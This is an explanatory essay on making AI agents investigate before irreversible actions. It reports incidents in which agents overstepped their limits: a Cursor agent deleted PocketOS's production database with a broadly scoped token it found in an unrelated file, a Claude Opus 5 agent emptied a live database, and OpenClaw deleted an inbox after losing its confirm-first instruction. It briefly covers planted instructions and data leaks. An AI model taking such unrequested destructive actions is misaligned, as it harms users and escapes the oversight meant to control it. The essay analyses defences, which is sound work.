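# Mandatory investigation before irreversible actions by AI agents

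## What is a compulsory investigation phase, and what can happen without one?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a command or sending a request to another company's server, reads the result, and chooses again until it judges the task finished. The model produces only text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, supplies the tools, runs the actions and can block them. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to the coding agent Claude Code, describes the agent reading files, running commands and making changes while the user watches, redirects it or walks away.

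Read actions, such as opening a file or listing the databases in an account, only return information. Write actions, such as deleting data, sending messages or moving money, change something outside the agent. A write action is irreversible when nobody can restore what it changed, or when restoring it would take more money, time or effort than the affected people would accept.

An investigation phase is a period or step in which an agent may gather information but may not yet take the action in question. Many agents investigate without being required to, at least some of the time. The phase is compulsory when the harness or the system receiving the action blocks it until the agent has investigated.

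### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an AI agent deleted the company's live production database, which customers depend on. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as its model. The cloud provider Railway hosted the database. Most of what outsiders know about the sequence of events comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, an account that the founder, Crane, published the next day.

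The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system where developers try out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a login detail did not match what the other side expected. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's name for the disk that holds a service's data, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. Crane does not say what caused the mismatch, so the right repair is unclear, but the obvious read action was to compare the credential in the staging settings with the one the service expected. That would probably have shown whether a disk was involved in the fault.

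The agent needed authorization to delete a volume, so it went looking and found an API token in a file unrelated to the task. An API token is a string of characters that works as a password for programs. Crane had created this one to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could do almost everything else. In Railway's account of the episode, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explained that the token had account-wide access, the broadest level available, and conceded that the steps for creating a token had not made it obvious which level to pick. Crane, however, maintains that Railway's tokens had no scoping at all. A harmless query with the same token, such as a request to list the production volumes, would have succeeded, revealing that the token's access extended well beyond staging.

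The agent used a series of read actions to find the token, so it did gather information before it acted. But by Crane's account, it only looked into how to carry out the deletion, not what the deletion would affect. A rule that just required some reading first would not have stopped it.

The agent's delete request identified its target by volume ID and did not name an environment. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, which was online before the incident, distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is that volume in a specific environment, and gives a read query for each instance. The delete request acts on the volume. Of the lookups the agent could have made, the instance query was the most relevant to the error, because API users rely on it to find out which environment a volume is serving.

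Two more read actions would have shown what the deletion would destroy. Railway warns on the same page that the delete request "will permanently delete the volume and all its data". Railway's *Backups* lists the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups."

Reading the documentation would not have guaranteed a safe decision. Railway advertised a 48-hour window for recovering deleted volumes, but it covered only deletions that a person made in the web dashboard. Eleven days before the PocketOS loss, another Railway customer had run into the same problem. In *Postgres volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) described finding two volumes attached at the same place, deleting one through the API to clear the conflict, and mistakenly choosing the one with the production data. A Railway employee replied that the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard. An agent that had read about the window and checked nothing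 else would have gone ahead with more confidence and been just as wrong. The customer described the mistake as their own, so AI agents were not the only ones to make it.

Railway's server did not require confirmation. By Crane's count, the deletion took nine seconds and removed both the database and the backups stored with it. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, rental businesses had no record of the customers who came to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

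### Cause and blame

Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would stay within staging, and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume or read Railway's documentation. Headlines called this reply a confession. It is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, though it appears to support compulsory investigation. The model wrote it after the deletion, with the outcome and its own rules in its context, in answer to a question that presupposed a fault. Under those conditions, a language model can write a fluent explanation whether or not it matches what produced the command. A session log would show whether the agent opened the documentation, but not whether it "guessed".

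The rule the agent said it had broken also fits the incident poorly. It forbade destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, unless the user explicitly asked for them. A deletion request to a cloud provider is not a git command, so an agent could have obeyed the rule as written and still wiped the database.

Crane faults Cursor, which had advertised guardrails against destructive commands, but calls Railway's failures arguably worse because its interface destroyed live data on a single unconfirmed request and it kept the backups on the disk they were meant to protect. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported the same assessment, and also that many users on X blamed PocketOS for trusting an agent with critical work. These explanations can all be true, since a lookup by the agent, a narrower token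 or a delayed deletion would each have prevented the loss.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported Crane's announcement on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab explained that Railway keeps separate disaster copies off site; the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. The provider could therefore reverse an action that its documentation described as permanent, but only after a lost weekend, which shows that reversibility is a matter of degree. The recovery does little to excuse the agent, which had not checked whether the deletion could be undone.

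### A wrong address and a lost instruction

Three months later, a newer model made a similar mistake in a less obvious way. *Incident 1676* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI systems, dates the case to 28 July 2026. A developer had given Claude Opus 5 access to the live database of a personal website and left it to repair the database's structure. Antipov (2026) describes what happened in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, a Russian-language report based on the developer's Reddit post. The agent ran a command from Prisma, a tool for managing changes to databases. The command needed the address of a "shadow" database, but the agent supplied the live database's address. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated set of instructions, so two tables missing from those instructions disappeared entirely. The lost data included users,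 reviews and nearly 130 catalogue entries. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

A shadow database is a scratch copy in which Prisma replays the history of structural changes to work out what the real database should look like. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post from Prisma's maker that also promotes a new version of Prisma, explained that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run, without a confirmation prompt. The documentation warned users not to give the two databases the same address, but the tool did not enforce this. The agent would have caught the error with a read action that compared two lines of text, the address it was about to pass and the production address in the project's settings.

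This case is awkward for anyone designing an investigation phase, because the command, `prisma migrate diff`, would normally count as a read action, judging by its name and ordinary use. It compares two versions of a database's structure and reports the difference. A harness that sorted commands by name could well have allowed it during the investigation phase, and the agent would have destroyed the database while still investigating.

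In the February 2026 case, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, had connected the agent OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm with her before acting. It began rapidly deleting her inbox anyway, and she had to switch off her computer to stop it. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026) reports that she had first tried the arrangement on a dummy inbox, but her real inbox was too big, and the agent lost the original instruction while working through it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and Anthropic's guide to Claude Code warns that performance degrades as the window fills. Yue's requirement existed only as a sentence in that text, so once it dropped out, nothing else prevented the agent from acting without confirmation. She called it a rookie mistake. A small-scale test could not have revealed it, because the dummy inbox never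 filled the window.

Similar reports continued through the autumn. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. All such reports come from people who chose to publicize their losses. People don't post about agents that delete the right volume, so we can learn from these cases how such losses happen, but we can't estimate how often.

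### Should agents have to look, and will the looking count?

Investigation before an irreversible action could be compulsory, or the agent could judge for itself when it needs to know more. The PocketOS lookups would have taken seconds and saved a weekend. But a requirement applies to every covered action, including the great majority where the agent was right to begin with, so the extra time and computation add up. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* advises developers to remove explicit verification instructions from their prompts, on the grounds that the model already verifies its own work and that such instructions waste computation without improving quality. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes a broader move away from rules, in which the company cut more than 80 per cent of the standing instructions in Claude Code for its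 newest models and measured no loss on its coding evaluations.

That evidence bears only partly on irreversible actions. The instructions that Anthropic wants removed mostly concern checking finished work, and a developer can redo a botched piece of code. A coding evaluation also may not detect reckless behavior if the agent reaches the correct answer and the test environment contains nothing valuable to destroy. Anthropic published the second piece on 24 July, four days before its Opus 5 model emptied the 22 tables. An average over coding tasks would not capture that kind of event, although one incident on a personal website does not refute a policy.

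The other question is how to keep a requirement from becoming box-ticking, where the agent carries out the required check in a way that cannot change the decision that follows. The PocketOS agent could have satisfied a demand for "investigation" with its search for a token. It could also have written that the volume belonged to staging, which it apparently took to be true. A check can prevent a mistake only if it can produce a result that counts against the action, and if something then stops the action.

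People who build and use these systems have answered in roughly four ways.

- **Compulsory checks.** The software should refuse a dangerous action until a stated condition holds (a tool gate), as Madden proposes for database changes, each of which would carry a test of the database's current state that has to pass first.
- **The agent's own judgement.** A capable model already looks when it needs to, and fixed rules mostly get in its way; this is the direction of Anthropic's advice on prompting its newest models.
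- **Human approval.** A person should decide before the stakes become high, a principle that Anthropic also endorses, in *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, and that Crane sharpens into a demand for confirmations that no agent can complete by itself.
- **Undoable actions.** The provider should make the mistake survivable, as Railway did within a week of the PocketOS loss when it announced, in *Changelog #0288* (2026), that volume deletions through the API would now stay recoverable for 48 hours.

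## Which actions cannot be undone, and can more of them be made undoable?

A harness that blocks irreversible actions until the agent has investigated must first recognize which actions are irreversible. An action's name is a poor guide, as the Prisma command that emptied 22 tables showed. Whether an edit or deletion is reversible depends on its exact target, what was saved beforehand and what other people have done since.

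### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes, R0 to R4, and assigns one to each of 536 tools. All the tools use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to outside software.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Tools | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to recover | Listing the changes staged in Git | 333 | Act freely |
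| R1, restorable | Writing back the exact earlier state | Making a Git commit | 31 | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | 18 | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Closing a browser tab | 39 | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or adequate compensation exists | Running any write query on a database | 115 | Never act alone |

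Exact restoration requires that someone recorded the earlier state in full, that the actor behind the change can already write that state back without help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The PocketOS deletion would be R3, because only Railway's staff could bring the data back.

The same tool can be harmless or ruinous, depending on the arguments the agent passes to it. Waghmare and Sufi classify each tool by the worst it can do, and lower the class only for specific calls that they can recognize as safe. A database query doesn't count as safe just because it begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading data, since it can also call a function that writes data. A tool missing from the registry counts as R4, unless its maker has attached hints about its effects and the harness is set to trust them.

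The hints are labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated them into classes for the 481 tools whose hints they could verify, and 118 of the results differed from the registry. Some of these mismatches were unavoidable, because no combination of hints translates into R2. Many of the others would affect when an agent has to ask for approval. If approval were required for R2 and above, an agent relying on the hints would skip it for 20 tools that need it under the registry, and ask for it for 41 that don't. Ten tools classed as irreversible in the registry have a read-only hint.

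The registry's disagreements with the toolmakers don't show that the toolmakers are wrong. The registry is a draft that AI helped to write. In the one attempt to check it, Sufi, a coauthor, rated 148 tools and matched the registry on 75, rating 67 higher and six lower. For 139 of the tools, Sufi approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. At least one proposal was wrong, because it rated a browser search tool as harmless without accounting for an option to write the results to a file. Since Sufi worked mostly from suggested ratings, the 75 matches are weak evidence of how often two independent judges would agree.

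The review kept 30 of the 34 tools that the registry placed in R4, but only one of the 31 in R1. Much of the disagreement was about who could carry out the recovery and whether to count the chance that an outsider had seen the change. So even a reviewer who shared the registry's assumptions rarely accepted a claim of exact restoration, and a harness would rely on that claim to let a write action through without asking.

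### Searching for a way back

When an agent makes a call, the harness could also work out how to undo it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that searches for a sequence of actions that would reverse the call before it runs, and refuses the call if it finds none that is good enough.

The search relies on a hand-written list of what reverses each tool. A tool may have an exact inverse, an inverse that works only under a stated condition, or a compensating action that leaves some loss, such as a cancellation fee. Or it may have nothing, either because it uses something up for good or because its effect leaves the system. The author of the list attaches a weight w, between 0 and 1, for confidence in each entry. An exact inverse scores w. A conditional inverse scores w if the condition holds in the current database and 0 otherwise. Compensation scores w × (1 − loss), and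 an action with no way back scores 0. The gate walks backwards from the latest proposed step, assembles an inverse sequence π and gives it the score of its weakest step u:

φ(π) = min φ(u), taken over all steps u in π

It refuses anything that scores below 0.80. A sequence with one perfect inverse (1.0) and one cancellation (0.81) scores 0.81 and passes. Adding a message to a customer drops the score to 0.

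Kang and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, where agents deal with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of six models and three businesses. Four of the weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on airline tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Stronger models often scored lower with the gate, and the largest drop was 0.24, for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on shop tasks. The gate had blocked that model's attempts to process returns 150 times and exchanges 103 times, though either can be what a customer asked for.

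It is also unclear whether the search contributed anything. Kang and colleagues reran the airline tasks with a version of the list that left almost every write action without an inverse, so the gate blocked nearly all of them. The gain was 0.087, against 0.080 with the full list. The gate never executed the inverse sequences, so nobody knows how many would have worked. Task scores also do not measure prevented harm. The shop results do show a flaw in blocking actions because they are irreversible, since an irreversible action can still be correct. A gate that required the agent to check the order and the customer's request before allowing the return would have avoided this problem.

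### What the agent knows and what it has done

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates the agent's knowledge from the state of the world. The agent's knowledge is text in its context window, so the harness can always roll it back by cutting that text back to an earlier point. The world can be rolled back only as far as the agent's actions allow. The paper sorts actions into those that leave the world unchanged, those that have an exact inverse, those that can be compensated for, and those that can be neither reversed nor compensated for.

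Zhai and colleagues had in mind users who change their minds halfway through a task, when the agent may already have done something that conflicts with the new instructions. If the agent has only read, there is nothing to undo. If the action was compensable, the agent must accept some loss to offset it, and if it was irreversible, nothing the agent does next can fully satisfy the user. The proof follows directly from the definitions of the classes, so it is mainly useful for locating the problem, which better planning cannot fix once an email has been sent. They recommend changing the tools, for example by adding a cancellation function, or ordering the work so that irreversible steps come late. An investigation phase is a version of the second remedy, since an agent that has only read can drop any plan with nothing to undo.

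Their experiment suggests that rolling back saves much more work than restarting. In a benchmark with simulated tools, the user contradicted something the agent had already done. Agents that rolled back to just before the first conflicting action discarded 0.78 completed steps per run, while agents that restarted discarded 11.41. Quality was about the same, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5 respectively.

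Rolling back an agent's memory without also undoing its actions can be dangerous. An agent restored to a point before it made a payment has no memory of paying and may pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, lists such duplicates among the known failures after a restart.

The schemes disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi would class a message to an outsider as R4 because a correction does not make the reader forget the original. The class depends on how much lasting effect the scheme's designer will accept, so an organization has to set that limit before it can write a rule.

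### How many actions are irreversible?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the best available figure for how often agents take irreversible actions. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' software had made through its models in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude reviewed each call alongside the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, and judged that 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example.

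In Anthropic's sample, 0.8 per cent of calls were irreversible. That is far below the 21 per cent of tools that Waghmare and Sufi place in R4, but a tool can be available and seldom used. Agents spend much of their time reading and editing files, and nearly half the calls in the sample came from software engineering. The sample also counts calls rather than tasks, which gives extra weight to long runs of small edits. At that rate, an agent that makes 125 calls in a task will make one irreversible call on average.

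The estimate could be too high or too low. Anthropic could not tell real actions from simulated ones, so some of the 8,000 probably affected nothing. But the count could also miss irreversible actions, because a model that judges an action from the agent's context can repeat the agent's mistakes. In the PocketOS transcript, the destructive call may have looked like the removal of a disposable staging disk.

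A low share of irreversible calls weakens the objection that mandatory investigation would slow everything down, provided the harness can identify those calls. But a cautious gate stops many more, so a designer who expects to interrupt one call in a hundred could end up interrupting one in five. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded runs from two benchmarks in which nobody was attacking the agent. The rules would have triggered approval requests for 1,904 of the 8,761 calls, or 22 per cent. This figure is not directly comparable with the share of irreversible calls, because the rules also stop compensable actions and many of the tasks involve changing bookings and orders.

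### Snapshots and other people's work

If the harness could reverse any mistake, agents would have less reason to investigate first. However, *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any rollback mechanism.

The usual way to make an agent's actions undoable is to take a snapshot, a saved copy of its working environment. Snapshots can now be taken with little added running time. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that takes one after every tool call. This added about 1 per cent to the running time of nine system administration tasks and less than 3 per cent to that of 16 software build and configuration tasks. Conventional full snapshots added 20 and 59 per cent respectively.

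A snapshot restores only what it covers. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that many agent frameworks restore files but not the memory of running programs, so the programs continue from a state that no longer matches the files. In some storage systems, restoring an old snapshot also discards everything recorded since, including the evidence of what went wrong. For this reason, YoloFS, a file system for agents presented in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), keeps a journal of the abandoned changes.

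Undoing an agent's action is harder when someone else has changed the same file since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file and then had a second writer change a different paragraph. In all four versions of the file they tried, restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's edit and the second writer's. The restore still passed the usual test of a backup, because the file matched the original byte for byte.

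A three-way merge did better. It compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file, and removes only what the agent put in. It kept the second writer's paragraph in all four versions. When the agent and the second writer had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged, and a person would have had to resolve the conflict.

The documented way to undo a Git commit is to move the branch back one commit from the latest. This failed in a test where a colleague had committed after the agent. The command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file was still on disk. In another test, the agent committed while a merge was pending, and the undo restored the files but not the markers Git uses to record that a merge is in progress. Waghmare and Sufi had put `git_commit` in R1, and they took this as evidence that the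 label needs a condition.

The tests on SQLite, a small database program, produced a similar loss. An agent created a table, and someone else added a row to it. Dropping the table to undo the agent's action returned the database to its earlier state but destroyed the row. Zhai and colleagues give creating and deleting a file as an example of an exact inverse, but this holds only if nobody else has written to the file. Changes to existing rows were safer to reverse when the harness saved the old values and restored them only if the row still held the agent's values. If someone had edited the row since, the command matched nothing and the newer value survived. SQLite's ROLLBACK command could not undo the changes because the tool had made each one final before returning.

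Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to probe particular claims, with two or four variants of each, so the cases show that such losses can happen, but not how often. They also don't test a second writer acting during the restoration itself, which could be worse. Even so, before an agent can safely undo its work on a shared file or database, it has to investigate who has changed what since.

### Delays and rehearsals

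A provider can also keep deleted data for a while. Railway's 48-hour hold, introduced after the PocketOS loss, is one example, and Abdelwahab says the company now also delays removing backups. With these delays, the PocketOS weekend would probably have been only a short outage. But a delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion before the data is removed. A rental business will notice missing bookings within a day, but an archive of old invoices might go unopened for months.

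Delaying a deletion can also make it look as though it failed. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a post on Railway's forum, meirelon complained that deletions reported success but did nothing. The deletions had worked, but the volume stayed in the list during the 48-hour delay, and the user took this as proof of failure and kept repeating the command. An agent could draw the same conclusion and might then look for a more forceful way to delete. Railway had emailed a restoration link, but an agent working through the API may never see the email.

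A rehearsal, or dry run, lets the harness check an action's effects before they become real. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) runs an agent's local changes in a shadow copy of its workspace and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. The system applies the changes and releases the messages only when the whole task passes a set of rules. In one test, the agent ran a clean-up command inside a folder it had permission to use. Nothing about the call looked suspicious, but it deleted more files in the shadow copy than the policy allowed, so the system discarded the changes.

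Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows that Chen and colleagues constructed, while stand-ins for existing defenses stopped 14. Chen and colleagues designed both the system and the test cases, so the margin would probably shrink on cases designed by others. Rehearsing a command has an advantage over asking an agent to think again, because the information comes from running the command rather than from the agent's beliefs about it. A rehearsal is a read action that can reveal a reason to stop, and the harness carries it out whether or not the agent would have chosen to.

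Rehearsal works only where software can imitate the effect. Cordon either rejects tools whose effects it cannot contain or records that they have crossed the boundary. Agents can also bypass a rehearsal. Railway's dashboard already collected changes for review before applying them, but the PocketOS agent sent its request straight to the API. The rehearsal also has to run on a real copy, and the Prisma command did not.

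### Where undo stops

Restoring a snapshot cannot undo every effect of an agent's actions. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025), which proposes snapshots for coding agents, notes that restoring files cannot "un-send" a request to another company's server. At best, the harness can send a second request that cancels the first, if the other company allows it.

A system can delay actions that it cannot undo. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. The system makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them, perhaps for a fee. It holds the email and tells the agent that the message is queued. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the other bookings and deletes the unsent email. In tests, it released all 500 emails that should have been sent and none of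 the 500 that should not have been.

That result depends on somebody classifying the email tool correctly. If the tool is labeled "reversible", the message is sent at once. Atomix also does not check the email's content. Mohammadi and colleagues leave a place for such a check just before release, but somebody else has to supply it. Without one, an email with the wrong price would still be sent if the booking otherwise succeeded.

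Actions that look like reading can also disclose data. When an agent fetches a web page, the address it requests can carry private data to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi therefore raise any call that could send data outside to R4 once the agent has read something in that session, unless the destination is on an approved list. They tested the rule on recorded attacks from a benchmark that planted hostile instructions for the agent to find. The rule would have stopped all 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action, while a rule that stopped only write actions would have stopped 18. Stopping the other 11 depended on treating web requests as possible leaks. An investigation phase that allows every read action can therefore still leak data, particularly if the agent can open both private files and the web.

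Making an action undoable can remove a useful check. Waghmare and Sufi simulated saving a copy before an agent added text to a private file, which lowers the action to R1 and drops the request for approval. Only 15 of 59 such additions met their conditions, and 14 of the 15 came from runs with planted instructions. The copies would have restored every file exactly, but the agent would have gone ahead without asking, and any bad addition would have stayed in the file until someone read the notification and decided to restore the copy.

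An agent can rely on undo instead of investigating first when the change is private, the saved copy is complete and someone will check the result soon. Cancelling a refundable booking limits the loss to a fee. A sent message, a public post or a settled payment cannot be undone, so any checking has to happen before the harness releases it.

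## When is it worth finding out more before acting?

An agent required to check before acting could always check a little more. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to work out how much checking is worthwhile. The value of information is how much better a result the agent can expect if it learns something before choosing than if it chooses now. If that improvement is worth more than the money, time or computation needed to learn it, the agent should check first.

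Ronald Howard gave the idea its familiar form in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*. In his example, a construction company is preparing a sealed bid for a contract that will go to the lowest bidder, and a clairvoyant offers to reveal the lowest rival bid. The company works out its best response to each bid the clairvoyant might reveal and averages the resulting profits, weighted by how likely it thinks each bid is. It then subtracts the profit it expects from its best bid without the clairvoyant's help. The difference is the value of perfect information, the most the company should pay the clairvoyant.

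Real sources make mistakes, so the value of imperfect information matters more in practice. The calculation is the same, except that the company averages over what the source might report and allows for the chance that the report is wrong. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) developed methods for applying this reasoning to sampling problems, such as how many items to inspect before accepting a batch.

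In both cases, information has value only if it could change the choice. If the company would submit the same bid whatever it heard, it should pay nothing for the information. A box-ticking check is worth nothing for the same reason, however accurate it is.

### One deletion, worked through

Suppose an agent is tidying a cloud account and finds a storage volume that looks unused. Deleting it would save $50, but would cost $100,000 if a live service depends on it. Leaving it alone gains and loses nothing. The true chance that a service depends on it is 2 per cent. The agent can run a query, costing $2 in time and computation, that shows which service, if any, is using the volume.

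Call the benefit B, the loss L and the probability of harm p. Without the query, the expected result of deleting is:

(1 − p)B − pL = 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 100,000 = −1,951

Leaving the volume alone yields $0, so a well-informed agent leaves it. If the query is perfectly reliable, the agent can delete in the 98 per cent of cases where deletion is safe and refuse in the rest, for an expected result of (1 − p)B, or $49. The query raises the expected result from $0 to $49, so it is worth $49, or $47 after its cost.

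For an agent that would otherwise have deleted, the same query helps in a different way, by sparing it the expected loss pL. An agent that makes the better choice without the query gains whichever of the two amounts is smaller:

value of perfect information = min((1 − p)B, pL)

The query is worth only $49, even though it can prevent a $100,000 loss, because without it the agent would refuse to delete and so would never suffer the loss. The query only adds the chance to collect the $50 when deleting is safe.

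The agent needs only a rough estimate of p to see that it should run the query. A perfect query that costs $2 is worth running whenever the probability of harm is between 1 in 50,000 and 96 per cent. Below that range, harm is too unlikely to justify spending $2 on the query, and above it, the deletion is too unlikely to be safe.

An agent can be wrong by more than that. Suppose it believes that p is 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000, perhaps because the volume's name contains the word "test". It values the query at min(50, 1), or about $1, which is less than the $2 cost, so it skips the query and deletes the volume. Its arithmetic is correct, but the true expected result is −$1,951, whereas running the query would have given +$47. The PocketOS agent, which apparently mistook the production volume for a staging disk, could have reasoned the same way.

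Overestimating the risk is a cheap mistake. If the true risk is 1 in 100,000 and an agent believes it is 50 per cent, the agent pays $2 for information worth $1. That wastes $1, compared with an average loss of $1,998 from the overconfident agent's mistake.

These calculations treat every dollar as equally important. If a $100,000 loss would bankrupt a small company, the company should count that loss as more than 2,000 times as bad as missing a $50 saving, which strengthens the case for a check even when the agent is otherwise confident. The choice of measure can also affect which check looks best. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* compares two measures, the price someone would pay for information and the gain in expected utility from using it. They are certain to rank sources of information in the same order only if the decision-maker's utility function is linear or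 exponential.

### Checks that miss some of the danger

Suppose now that the query misses some of the services that depend on a volume. It never raises a false alarm, but it catches only a share s of the dangerous cases. An agent that deletes whenever the query finds nothing can expect:

(1 − p)B − p(1 − s)L

| Share of dangerous cases caught | Expected result of deleting on an all-clear | Value of the check, before its cost |
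|---|---|---|
| 90% | −$151 | $0 |
| 97.55% | $0 | $0 |
| 99% | $29 | $29 |
| 100% | $49 | $49 |

A check that catches 90 per cent of dangerous cases is worth nothing to a well-informed agent here, because it cannot change the agent's decision. The agent would refuse to delete without the check, and it should still refuse after an all-clear.

The check raises an alarm in 90 per cent of dangerous cases, but the agent needs to know how likely danger is when there is no alarm. It can calculate this with Bayes' theorem, which the University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, a course on engineering decisions, teaches using an economist's record of predicting the market. In the deletion example, an all-clear from the check reduces the risk from 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. This is still too high, because deletion is only worthwhile when the risk is below B/(B + L), or about 0.05 per cent.

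The same check is much more useful for an overconfident agent that would have deleted the volume without checking. It cuts the average loss from $1,951 to $153, including the cost of the check. That is still worse than leaving the volume alone, so a rule that requires this check and lets agents proceed on an all-clear would be much better than no rule but slightly worse than a ban.

False alarms matter far less than misses in this example, since each one only forgoes a $50 saving. A check that catches every dangerous deletion but wrongly blocks 40 per cent of safe ones would be worth $29.40, about the same as a check that never blocks a safe deletion but misses 1 per cent of the dangerous ones. A designer who has to choose between the two kinds of error should therefore accept many false alarms to avoid a few misses, at least where refusing to act loses little.

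### When to stop looking

A check that is worthless by itself can be valuable in combination with others. Suppose the agent can run several different checks, each of which costs $2 and independently catches 90 per cent of dangerous cases. The agent stops at the first alarm and leaves the volume alone, and it deletes the volume only if every check comes back clear.

| Checks planned | Chance that a dangerous volume passes them all | Expected result, after costs |
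|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −$153.00 |
| 2 | 1% | $25.04 |
| 3 | 0.1% | $41.08 |
| 4 | 0.01% | $40.92 |

The best plan has three checks. After the third, the remaining risk is about 1 in 49,000, and a fourth check would cost $2 but reduce the expected loss by only $1.84.

An agent that values each check separately would miss a pair of checks that are useful only together, because it would work out that the first check alone could not change its decision and stop there. The agents in *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimate the value of one question at a time, so they could make this mistake.

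Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, presented a general rule for stopping. The investigator first decides what risk of each kind of mistake is tolerable. For the deletion, let α be the tolerable chance of calling a dangerous volume safe, and β the tolerable chance of calling a safe one dangerous. After each observation, the investigator computes a likelihood ratio:

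Λ = probability of the results so far if the volume is safe ÷ probability of the same results if it is dangerous

Evidence of safety raises Λ and evidence of danger lowers it. The agent accepts that the volume is safe once Λ reaches about (1 − β)/α, rejects it once Λ falls to about β/(1 − α), and keeps investigating while Λ is between the two. In the example, a safe volume always gives an all-clear and a dangerous one gives an all-clear 10 per cent of the time, so each all-clear multiplies Λ by 10. If the agent tolerates a 0.1 per cent chance of passing a dangerous volume, the upper limit is 1,000, which it reaches after three all-clears. A single alarm reduces Λ to zero and ends the search.

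The sequential probability ratio test stops collecting observations once the evidence favors one of two hypotheses strongly enough. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. This is an argument against requiring a fixed number of checks, because an agent with a quota must keep checking after the answer is clear and may stop while the answer is still in doubt.

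The rule depends on knowing how much each observation adds. If an agent reads the same outdated settings file three times, the second and third readings add nothing, and Λ should stay at 10. An agent that counted them as new evidence would put the odds of safety at 49,000 to 1 instead of the correct 490 to 1. It would then delete, with an expected loss of $151 before the cost of the readings.

### Can free information do harm?

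If looking cost nothing, it might seem that an agent should always look. I. J. Good proved a theorem to this effect in 1967. Suppose an agent can observe one of several possible results e before choosing an action a. Writing EU for expected utility, Good's theorem is:

Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max EU(a)

The left side is what the agent can expect if it looks and then picks the best action for what it sees, and the right side is what it can expect if it chooses now. The inequality holds because, for each result, the best action given that result is at least as good as the action the agent would have taken without looking, so the same is true on average over all results. If some result would lead the agent to a strictly better action, looking is strictly better.

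The argument is older than Good's paper. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner in a 1931 article by Hosiasson and says that Frank Ramsey had reached a similar result in an unpublished note.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow set out the theorem's assumptions. The agent maximizes expected utility and updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem. Looking uses no time, money or other resources, closes off no opportunity, and does not change the facts on which success depends. The agent learns exactly which of several mutually exclusive results has occurred. The theorem is about expected utility, so free information can still mislead the agent in a particular case.

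Ahmed and Salow offer two counterexamples that arise when these assumptions fail. One uses an unmarked clock whose hand can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A viewer who glances at it can locate the hand only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the viewer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, so the viewer wrongly thinks the position is probably even. Likewise, if the position is even, the viewer thinks it is probably odd. Suppose bets on "odd" and "even" each cost 60 cents and return a dollar if they win. The viewer would sensibly decline both before looking, but would always buy the losing one after looking.

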